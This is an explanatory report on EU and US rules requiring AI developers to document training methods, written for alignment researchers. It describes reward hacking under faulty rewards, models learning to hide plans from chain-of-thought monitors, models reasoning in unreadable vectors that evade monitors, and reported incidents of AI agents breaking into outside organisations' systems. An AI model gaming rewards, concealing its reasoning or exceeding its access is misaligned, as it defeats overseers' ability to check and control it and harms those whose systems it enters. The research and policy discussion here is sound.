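# Legal duties to disclose how AI models are trained

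## What a training method is and who might be told about it

The European Union, California and New York now require developers of the most capable AI models to record, file or publish information about those models. Illinois has added a law on audits, and some other laws cover only training data. Some of this information concerns how a developer trained its model, which is of particular interest to independent alignment researchers. These researchers study whether AI systems pursue the aims their makers intended, and they are not the developer's employees or contractors.

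The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, found that a few developers are very open, but that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models, and least about models used only inside the company. How far a law changes this depends on whether it covers the training method at all, how much detail developers must give, when they must give it, and who may read it.

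### How developers make a model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, and often images and audio, and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting that material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour and skills.

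A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out in words before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. One AI system immediately answered "sugar cube" and then had to explain away the colour. Another wrote out a chain of thought first. It checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, ruled out the pencil and the candle, and answered "coffee bean".

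Models get better at this kind of working largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the training software adjusts it towards those that score well. In training on the riddle, the model might write eight attempts, each with its own reasoning and answer, and a short program would give one point to every attempt that ends in "coffee bean" and none to the rest. If three attempts are right, the average score is 3/8, so each right attempt is 5/8 above the average and each wrong one is 3/8 below it. The software then changes the weights to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so, in proportion to those gaps. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) used this arithmetic, also with groups of eight.

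After many thousands of riddles, sums and programming tasks, the model is better at whatever earned points. In this example, only the answer was scored, not the lines of reasoning about the pencil and the candle. A developer could choose a training method that also scores the reasoning, for instance by taking points off when it is long-winded or offensive.

### Method, data, computation and test results

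The training method is the procedure developers use to make a model: its stages, what each stage rewards or optimises, and the main design choices. Laws often fail to distinguish it from three other kinds of information. Training data are the texts the model learned to predict and the problems it practised on. The amount of computation is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Test results record how the finished model performs, such as the share of new problems it solves or how often it helps with requests it should refuse.

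You cannot work out any one of these four from the other three. Two developers could use the same riddles and the same amount of computation, and report the same scores, even though one graded only the answers and the other also graded the reasoning. Architecture, the layout of the network, is harder to classify. It is a property of the model more than of the procedure, but it is also one of the main design choices, and some methods work only with a particular layout.

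The count of operations deserves some care, because several of the laws use it to decide which models they cover. A better method can lower the count. In distillation, for example, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. (Somebody has to pay for the teacher first, so distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward.)

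### What the method tells an alignment researcher

Anyone with access to a finished model can test it, but researchers also have a reason to know how it was trained. Training pushes a model towards whatever behaviour was rewarded, which may differ from what the developer intended. A researcher who knows what was rewarded knows where to look for the difference.

Yan and Hewitt built three small cases of such a difference. They took three open models and, for each task, trained one copy on a reward that matched the instructions and another on a faulty reward. In the first task, the instructions set a word limit, and the model received the faulty reward only for answers that broke it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and it received the faulty reward for preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude. In the third, a programming task, it received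 the faulty reward for solutions that passed some of the test cases but failed others.

The copies trained with faulty rewards misbehaved 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. A second language model read the task and the written reasoning but flagged only 18% of the offending attempts. Some answers were three times the word limit, even though the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it.

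A tester could have found the first fault by counting words, without knowing anything about the reward, but only if they had thought to count them. Fewer testers would think to check whether a model favours one company's prose, and someone who had read a description of the reward would check that first. Yan and Hewitt planted the faults on purpose, so their percentages do not carry over to commercial models. But their remedy depends on scored training attempts, which outsiders normally lack. They showed a language model a selection of these attempts with their scores, had it describe what the reward seemed to favour, and trained models with that description in the prompt. Detection improved by 0.24 or 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the measure, because the models now wrote openly about the faulty reward.

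Other questions about method are hard to settle from outputs however clever the tester. One is whether the developer graded the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among others, explain why it matters. If only the final answer earns points, training puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look respectable, and a monitor that reads it may find a plan to misbehave. Once the reasoning itself earns points, training also favours reasoning that pleases the grader. A clean chain of thought then has two explanations: the model had no bad plan, or it learned not to write one down. (Korbak and colleagues allow that grading the reasoning might also make it safer, and leave the balance open.)

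Two leading developers have accidentally graded chains of thought (CoT). Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward calculation, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research. The same error had already affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood guesses that reading 100 random samples of what went into the reward calculation would probably have caught it. An employee could do that in a few hours, but outsiders don't have access to the samples.

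The OpenAI case shows how much testing can establish when the developer cooperates. Some graders in OpenAI's reinforcement learning could see the model's chains of thought. OpenAI looked for resulting damage and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and says OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry, but it also describes a possibility that the published tests could not exclude. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while OpenAI's general measure of readable reasoning stayed flat. The reviewer puts the chance of this sort of suppression at perhaps 3%.

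To put a firmer limit on it, the reviewer would have to know how much reinforcement learning the model went through, and OpenAI withheld that figure as commercially sensitive. The figure is an amount of computation, and it mattered only because the reviewer already knew something about the method. For other models, a developer's statement that it did not grade the reasoning would not settle the matter. Redwood Research points out that a model can pick up unreliable reasoning from the outputs of older models in its training data, or from rewards on its answers that also affect its reasoning. A researcher therefore needs to know every stage of training and what each stage rewarded.

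### Who might read a disclosure

Developers have reasons to keep such accounts short. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want outsiders to see both raw chains of thought and relevant architectural details, because the text alone does not show whether the model is also reasoning in some other way. But they accept that rivals could train their own models on the raw reasoning, and cite Anthropic's concern that architectural details are prone to leak. They would therefore share this material only with qualified outsiders: evaluators who work inside the company, verification bodies, governments and accredited researchers.

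Legislators face the same trade-off. A legal duty to disclose can have any of five kinds of reader.

- The public can read whatever a developer must post on its website. So can competitors, which gives the developer its strongest reason to stay vague. Publication is also the only route that reaches an independent researcher without anyone's permission.
- Downstream providers are companies that build someone else's model into their own AI systems. They need to know what the model can do and how to connect to it, and have less use for the history of its rewards.
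- A regulator that must ask can demand a file that the developer keeps. Until an official decides to ask, the file stays where it is. New methods are awkward here, since an official who has never heard of one has little reason to ask about it.
- A regulator that receives information unasked gets it by a set date or after a set event, such as a release. Officials can then learn of a method that they did not suspect, though confidentiality rules may stop them from passing it on.
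- A paid auditor works for the developer under contract, sees internal documents and reports a conclusion. If the task is to check that the company followed its own safety policy, the auditor may have no cause to look at the training method at all.

A reader who is given information in confidence can still produce something public. Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), companies would publish enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. One option is to publish the model's opaque serial depth, a single number that is roughly the length of the longest chain of dependent steps the model can compute without producing readable text. A third party would verify the number and would not need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and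 a channel for whistleblowers might be enough. The proposal is for voluntary practice, and voluntary access has so far been narrow. Davies and Bearman give the example of several developers showing internal models and raw chains of thought to METR, a non-profit evaluator, on agreed terms.

### A test case: a model that reasons without words

At each step, an ordinary language model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and reduces it to one word or piece of a word before taking the next step. This loses much of the information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a piece of a word at about 15 bits and a typical vector of 2,560 numbers at about 41,000, some 2,700 times as much. Researchers have therefore built models that skip the words. In the design described in *Ulterior Motives* (2026), the network repeatedly feeds its vector back in as the next input and returns to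 words only for the answer. Given the riddle, such a model would print "coffee bean" and leave no readable trace of a pencil or a candle.

The appeal of a model that loops its vectors is efficiency, but it leaves monitors with no reasoning to read. Korbak and colleagues explain that in the standard design, any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text at some point. In a model that loops its vectors, it doesn't. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that there is a tentative consensus in the industry that readable reasoning is worth preserving. Their team at Google DeepMind is also preparing for models without it.

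No company has confirmed that a leading model reasons in this way, according to Davies and Bearman. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Press reports said it had a "looped" design that allows more reasoning without text, which caused alarm (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*). OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, but it did say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that nobody intended this (Axios, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). OpenAI's safety overview also acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. Outsiders have therefore had to rely on press reports and partial statements to discuss the design of a product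 already on the market.

Now suppose that a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3×10^26 operations, using a new method that makes the model reason in internal vectors instead of words. Training ends on 1 February 2027. The company's staff start using the model on 1 March, and the company starts selling it in the EU, California and New York on 1 September.

For six months, therefore, the company uses the model only internally. The developer could describe the method much earlier. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a version of the measure that a developer can calculate before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment set-up. The developer could also give a true but useless description, such as "post-training included reinforcement learning", which leaves out the vectors. An alignment researcher would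 want to know that the model reasons in vectors, how many steps it can take between words, what training rewarded, and whether anything checked those steps.

In a variant of the case, the new method is so efficient that training the model takes only 6×10^25 operations. The revenue and dates stay the same, and the model's reasoning is no easier to read. The model is still above the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that its stricter duties apply, but it is now below the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use.

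## The EU AI Act's technical documentation duty

The company in the test case sells its model in the EU, where the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies. Chapter V of the Act governs general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Under Article 53(1)(a), the provider of such a model, usually its developer, must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and Annex XI lists the minimum contents. The provider keeps the documentation and gives it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

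A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties on high-risk AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the article as it stood on 27 July and marks no changes.

### What the file has to contain

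Section 1 of the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) applies to every provider that must draw up technical documentation. It requires a general description of the model: its intended tasks, the rules for its use, its release date and licence, the format of its inputs and outputs, and its architecture and number of parameters. It also requires information about how the provider built the model. Under point 2(b), the provider must describe the design specifications of the model and the training process, "including training methodologies and techniques", as well as "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

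Point 2(b) requires something very close to a full account of a training method, along with the provider's reasons for its choices. Points 2(c) and 2(d) cover data and computation separately, so a provider cannot satisfy 2(b) by describing its texts or reporting the number of operations. Because the wording names no particular technique, it also applies to methods invented after the legislators wrote it.

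The amount of detail the provider must give is less clear. The annex sets no length, and several phrases could justify a short answer. The file's contents need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and 2(b) ends with "as applicable". The opening of point 2 requires a "detailed description" of the elements of the model but only "relevant information" on the process of developing it. Since 2(b) deals with both, a provider's lawyer could argue that the provider must describe the network in detail but not the training. That argument is weak for design choices, because a provider cannot give the rationale for a choice without describing it.

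The sentence "post-training included reinforcement learning" would therefore fall short, because it names a technique but leaves out why the provider used it and what it optimised for. A more careful provider could still write a page that meets the Act's wording but is of little use to an alignment researcher. For the model that learned to solve riddles, the provider could truthfully say that it optimised for correct answers without adding that the grader never saw the reasoning. The reader would then not know whether the provider had graded the chain of thought.

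The word "designed" creates another gap, since it refers to what the provider intended. Anthropic accidentally exposed some of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward calculation, and a file written honestly before anyone noticed would have been wrong. The duty to keep the file up to date gives a provider a reason to correct such a mistake once it knows, but does not require anyone to read samples of what went into the reward.

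Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which face stricter duties under EU law. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists three additional requirements. The provider must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including results, criteria and metrics. Where applicable, it must also explain how the system's software components fit together. The requirement most relevant to training is to describe in detail, where applicable, the measures for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

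The grammar of that item allows two readings. It could require the provider to describe the adaptations themselves, meaning what it did to the model in post-training to shape its behaviour. It could also require a description of only the measures put in place to carry them out, which a provider might satisfy with an account of its teams and procedures. The first reading makes better sense in a file about a model. On that reading, Section 2 adds little to the subjects 2(b) already covers, since alignment and fine-tuning are part of the training process, but providers can no longer claim that they owe only "relevant information" about them.

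### What downstream providers receive

Article 53(1)(b) requires a second, shorter set of information for downstream providers, listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page. One heading covers the "process for its development", but the items under it are the technical means of integrating the model, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the data. The list does not include training methods, the reasons for design choices or what the model is optimised for.

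| Information | Authorities' file: every provider that owes one | Authorities' file: models with systemic risk | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detailed account of alignment and fine-tuning | No | Yes | No |
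| Type and origin of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computation used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

Both lists include architecture, which gives downstream providers one possible way to learn about an unusual method. A company that buys access to a model that loops its vectors is entitled to a statement of the architecture, including the loop. But Article 53(1)(b) also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so the provider could describe the network too generally to reveal the loop. The buyer's best reply would be that the information must give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The lack of readable reasoning is a serious limitation if the buyer had planned to use that reasoning to monitor the model.

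A downstream provider that gets too little information can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2), through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel also accepts complaints about the technical documentation, but downstream providers have no right to see it, so they will rarely know what is wrong with it.

### Which models need a file

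The duty covers general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidelines define as those trained with more than 10^23 operations and able to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That threshold is a thousandth of the 10^26 operations at which the California and New York laws begin to apply. The duty applies to providers that put such a model on the EU market, wherever their offices are, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*.

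Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its provider must also provide the information in Section 2 and meet the duties in Article 55 to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A better training method might bring a model below the 10^25 threshold, but the provider would still have to provide the technical documentation, including point 2(b), down to 10^23 operations.

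Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from the duties to prepare technical documentation and to give information to downstream providers. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

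If an open model is trained by a new procedure with 5×10^24 operations, its provider has to publish the architecture to qualify for the exemption, but not the training procedure. Researchers can download the weights and test the model as much as they like, but no official or outsider is entitled to a written account of what training rewarded. Without that account, researchers might not look for faults like the ones Yan and Hewitt planted.

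### When the file must exist

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). For models already on the market before that date, Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. Knowing which company provides a model is therefore not enough to tell which duties apply to it. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) makes this point about reading any enforcement action.

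The technical documentation for a new model must exist by the time the model is first released in the EU. Article 53 does not give a date, but the deadline follows from who has the duty. It applies to providers, and under the Act's definitions a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market.

It is hard to tell whether the duty covers models used inside the company, because the Act supports both readings. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.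 The Commission explained in its 2024 answers that a model with systemic risk does not qualify for that exception.

Under the Act's definitions, "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the Union. So if a company's engineers in Dublin use a systemic-risk model every day as a coding assistant, the company has arguably placed it on the market on the first day. If all its engineers work in San Francisco, the argument is much weaker. Wherever they work, the company can reply that writing code for the next model is research and development. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles, which helps the company here.

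This became a practical dispute in autumn 2026, after tests that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest its reach. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. Article 55 partly supports her view, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers are right, a company could use a new training method internally for months before it had to document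 the method for anyone.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission, without being asked, within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble expects providers to know this before training ends, because they plan their use of chips long in advance. But the provider only has to show that the model meets the condition, and a count of operations is enough for that. The Commission keeps a public list of models with systemic risk. Neither the notification nor the list has to include how the provider trained the model.

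### Changing the annexes

Article 53(6) allows the Commission to amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments" without a new law. It does this by delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under a power given to it by the European Parliament and the member states. Under Article 97, the Commission consults national experts before adopting the act. Parliament or the Council of member states then has three months to object, which can be extended by another three. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and is renewed automatically unless either institution objects.

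Point 2(b) covers new methods without an amendment, but an amendment would help by making the question specific. The Commission could add a line to Annex XI requiring providers to say whether the model can reason at length without producing readable text, or to report its opaque serial depth, the measure of unwritten reasoning. An evasive provider could get around a request for "key design choices" more easily than a request for one number.

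Article 53(5) also lets the Commission set methods of measurement and calculation so that entries in different files are comparable. The article mentions computation and energy "in particular", which suggests that the methods could cover other quantities too. A new item in Annex XI would still go only to the authorities, whereas the same item in Annex XII would go to every company that builds on the model.

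### How the file reaches the authorities

The AI Office does not receive the documentation automatically and has to use Article 91 to get it (European Commission, *Article 91*). The Commission may request the documentation a provider has drawn up, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance, without first suspecting a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can talk to the provider beforehand, and its scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request.

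Officials can discover an unfamiliar training method by asking for the whole Annex XI file, which should describe it. They don't need to know about the method beforehand, whereas to request additional information they have to specify what is missing. Their chance of discovering such a method therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office collects files routinely or waits until something has gone wrong.

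Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years after the model comes onto the market. Open models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from this duty too. So most American and Chinese models have a copy of their documentation in Europe, although the Commission still has to ask for it.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission may demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. An evaluator with that access could establish that a model feeds its vectors back into itself, but would find it much harder to learn what training had rewarded. Article 92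 refers to access to "the model", so it is unclear whether a provider would have to hand over the training code and the graders.

The Commission wants to do some of this testing on its own premises. It is building secure environments for examining the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarizes a report by the German technology site Heise. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or have it recalled.

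Article 78 limits what officials can pass on. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Authorities may request only information that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article makes an exception for disclosures that EU trade-secrets law permits, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. An independent alignment researcher who asks the AI Office for a provider's file cannot rely on this exception.

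Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to keep an adequate file, ignores a request, gives a misleading answer, or refuses access to the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, along with the powers to demand documents and model access. The duty to keep the file had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching it during that year.

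### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who acts for model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, was already reporting on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn about enforcing the Act that weekend, so Mondaq's date probably comes from her post. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions the post and reports that the Commission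 confirmed the requests on Tuesday, 1 September.

Reports also disagree about which companies received which requests. All of them mention more than 30 companies. According to Borak and Boursorama, that figure covers all the requests, both those on safety and security and those on copyright. According to Mondaq, it covers only the requests on copyright and training data, which went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 connects the figure with safety and security.

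Mondaq and the Commission can both be right, since if more than 30 companies received questions on copyright and training data, more than 30 received requests of some kind. Arab48's version is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Virkkunen later said that the safety questions had gone to the largest companies, and Mätzler reports that only providers of models with systemic risk received the extra questions under Article 55. So the safety requests probably reached a smaller group, whose size the Commission has not given.

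According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the safety requests concerned the companies' security measures, their use of outside experts to test models, and their monitoring of models already on the market. In the copyright requests, the Commission asked how providers comply with EU copyright law and required summaries of their training data. In these accounts, the Commission did not ask how a company had trained its model. Some requests may still have covered the Annex XI file, since Mätzler counts "drafting the necessary documentation" among the preparations that the AI Office now expects.

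According to Mätzler, each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which could sound optional. Mondaq says that, for certain AI systems the AI Office supervises, the Act now distinguishes a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, from a request by formal decision. Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction, and as written it requires the provider to supply the information. Nobody seems to have tested this. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that Virkkunen told the same group of journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had answered the safety questions.

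### What has followed since October

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported three days later that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient. These letters may have been the August requests. In the speech that Euronews covered, Virkkunen spoke of security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as before.

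The Commission sent new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen complained that the Commission still lacked complete information despite the companies' incident reports, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

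The Commission also wants information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises an article from the news site Rapporteur. Press reports a few weeks earlier about GPT-6 Astra's "looped" design were of this kind. This question comes closer to training methods than the others, because a full answer would have to cover architecture and what post-training rewarded, either of which could make a model's reasoning harder to read. But a company could give a much less detailed answer, for example that the model writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, without explaining why.

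If Astra's design differs from that of earlier models, the difference belongs in the Annex XI file under architecture and key design choices, and OpenAI would have owed that file from the day it released the model in the EU. The Commission could have asked for it then, but the question began with reports, and the Commission appears to have learned of the matter from outside, as with some of the security incidents. This suggests that officials have not been reading these files routinely, though the evidence is weak because the Commission may hold files it has not mentioned.

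Critics want the Commission to use its other powers as well. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much computation was used and what evaluations found. Claims about training methods would be harder to check, for the same reasons that an evaluation under Article 92 is a poor substitute for the file.

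Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations remain possible. None of these accounts reports an investigation or a fine. The latest is Mätzler's, dated 2 December 2026.

### The test case under the Act

The developer trains its model with 3×10^26 operations, 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The training run passes 10^25 when it is one-thirtieth complete, and the company knew from its plans that this would happen. It should therefore notify the Commission well before training ends on 1 February 2027. The duty to notify as soon as it knows would have little purpose if it applied only after the model was on the market, though the company could object that it is not a provider until then. The Commission learns from the notification that a very large model is coming and should go on the public list, but learns nothing about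 the vectors.

The staff begin to use the model on 1 March. If some of them work in the EU, the Commission can reasonably argue that the file is due that day. If none of them do, the company can probably wait. The file must exist by 1 September, when sales begin, under any reading of the Act.

The file should contain most of what an alignment researcher would want to know. The loop belongs under architecture. The decision to let the model reason in vectors is a key design choice, so the company has to record it and give its reason, presumably efficiency. The company also has to state what it designed the model to optimise for and describe alignment and fine-tuning in detail. The number of steps the model can take between words is less certain to appear. It is a design specification, but the annex does not name it, so a company could leave it out until an official noticed. If the company checked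 the steps, the checks should appear in the sections on evaluation and adversarial testing.

After that, the AI Office sees the file only if it asks for it. If it asks in September 2027, its staff can read about the method in the month of release. If it asks only about security and copyright, as it mainly did in 2026, the description of the method stays with the company and its European representative. Companies that buy access to the model receive a statement of its architecture, which may be vague. The public and independent researchers receive nothing about the method. If the company ignores a request or sends a misleading file, it can be fined up to 3% of its turnover, or $60 million if turnover is still $2 billion.

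In the variant, the model uses 6×10^25 operations, which is still six times the threshold, so the company must prepare the same notification and the same file by the same dates. A later version that needed only 9×10^24 operations would avoid the presumption of systemic risk, but the company would still have to record its training method under point 2(b) unless it released the model under an open licence.

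## The Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form

The Model Documentation Form in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice suggests that companies that sign the code write 400 words on the training process and another 200 on the reasons for the main choices. The AI Act itself does not set how much a provider must write about its training method.

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code after three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency chapter covers the documentation that Article 53 requires of every provider, and includes the Model Documentation Form. The other two chapters cover copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security.

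Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the Code adds nothing to a provider's duties under the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. However, guidelines from the European Commission (2025) reserve a presumption of compliance for companies that follow harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that will eventually replace the Code. This leaves signatories with less protection than some lawyers have suggested. According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a French law firm's guide, signatories should benefit from the presumption. Under the Transparency chapter, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider could complete the whole form and still have documented too little for the Act.

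### Who has signed, and what the others must do

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026. By September, its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, with eight names gone and one added. The Commission gives no reason for the changes on the page, and none of the eight was a leading developer.

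OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that its documentation is adequate. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must still keep the documentation. It must also tell the AI Office what it has done to comply and explain why that is enough, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and access to their models, because officials will know less about how they comply. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine if they have kept their commitments. The August 2026 requests suggest that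 the AI Office takes the choice of whether to sign seriously. According to Mätzler, the office expects providers either to have signed by now or to be meeting the substance of all three chapters in some other way.

Non-signatories therefore have to report on their compliance to the AI Office without being asked, which the Transparency chapter does not require of signatories. But the report need not describe the training method. Meta could say that it keeps a file on each model and explain how it checks the file, without revealing what the file contains.

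### The entries on training

Signatories do not have to use the *Model Documentation Form*, as long as they record all the information it requires. The Form has a column of boxes for each of three readers: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI systems, and downstream providers. A cross in a column shows that the entry is for that reader. The lengths below are recommendations, and a company can write more.

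| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | 20 words | 20 words | 20 words |
| Design specifications of the model | 100 words | 100 words | Nothing |
| Design specifications of the training process | 400 words | 400 words | Nothing |
| Decision rationale | 200 words | 200 words | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
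| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |

Under "Design specifications of the training process", the company gives "a general description of the main steps or stages", including the training techniques, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. Under "Decision rationale", it explains how and why it made the key choices. Together, these entries cover nearly everything in point 2(b) of Annex XI, on the training method.

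Lawyers could argue over whether Annex XI requires a detailed description of the training. The Form settles the question by requiring only a "general description" of both the model and the training process. The recommended length is 600 words for the training method and 1,400 for the written entries on data, which cover how the company obtained and cleaned its data and looked for unsuitable material and bias.

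### The sample answer

The Form includes a 78-word sample answer for the training process. In it, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them in two steps using Adam, a standard optimisation procedure. In the first step, the model learns to predict the next word of a large collection of text, passing over it once. This step uses the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving the right word a low probability. In the second step, the developer post-trains the model on a dataset of human preferences, passing over it ten times, to align the model with human values and make its responses more useful.

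A specialist would learn very little from this sample. The first step could describe almost any language model, and most of the second could describe almost any chatbot. The ten passes are the most informative detail, because a model trained on the same preferences ten times may pick up quirks of that dataset. But the sample omits what people were asked to prefer and how the developer used their choices. Some developers train a second model to predict people's preferences and use its scores as the reward. Others adjust the weights directly towards the preferred answers, which can fail in different ways.

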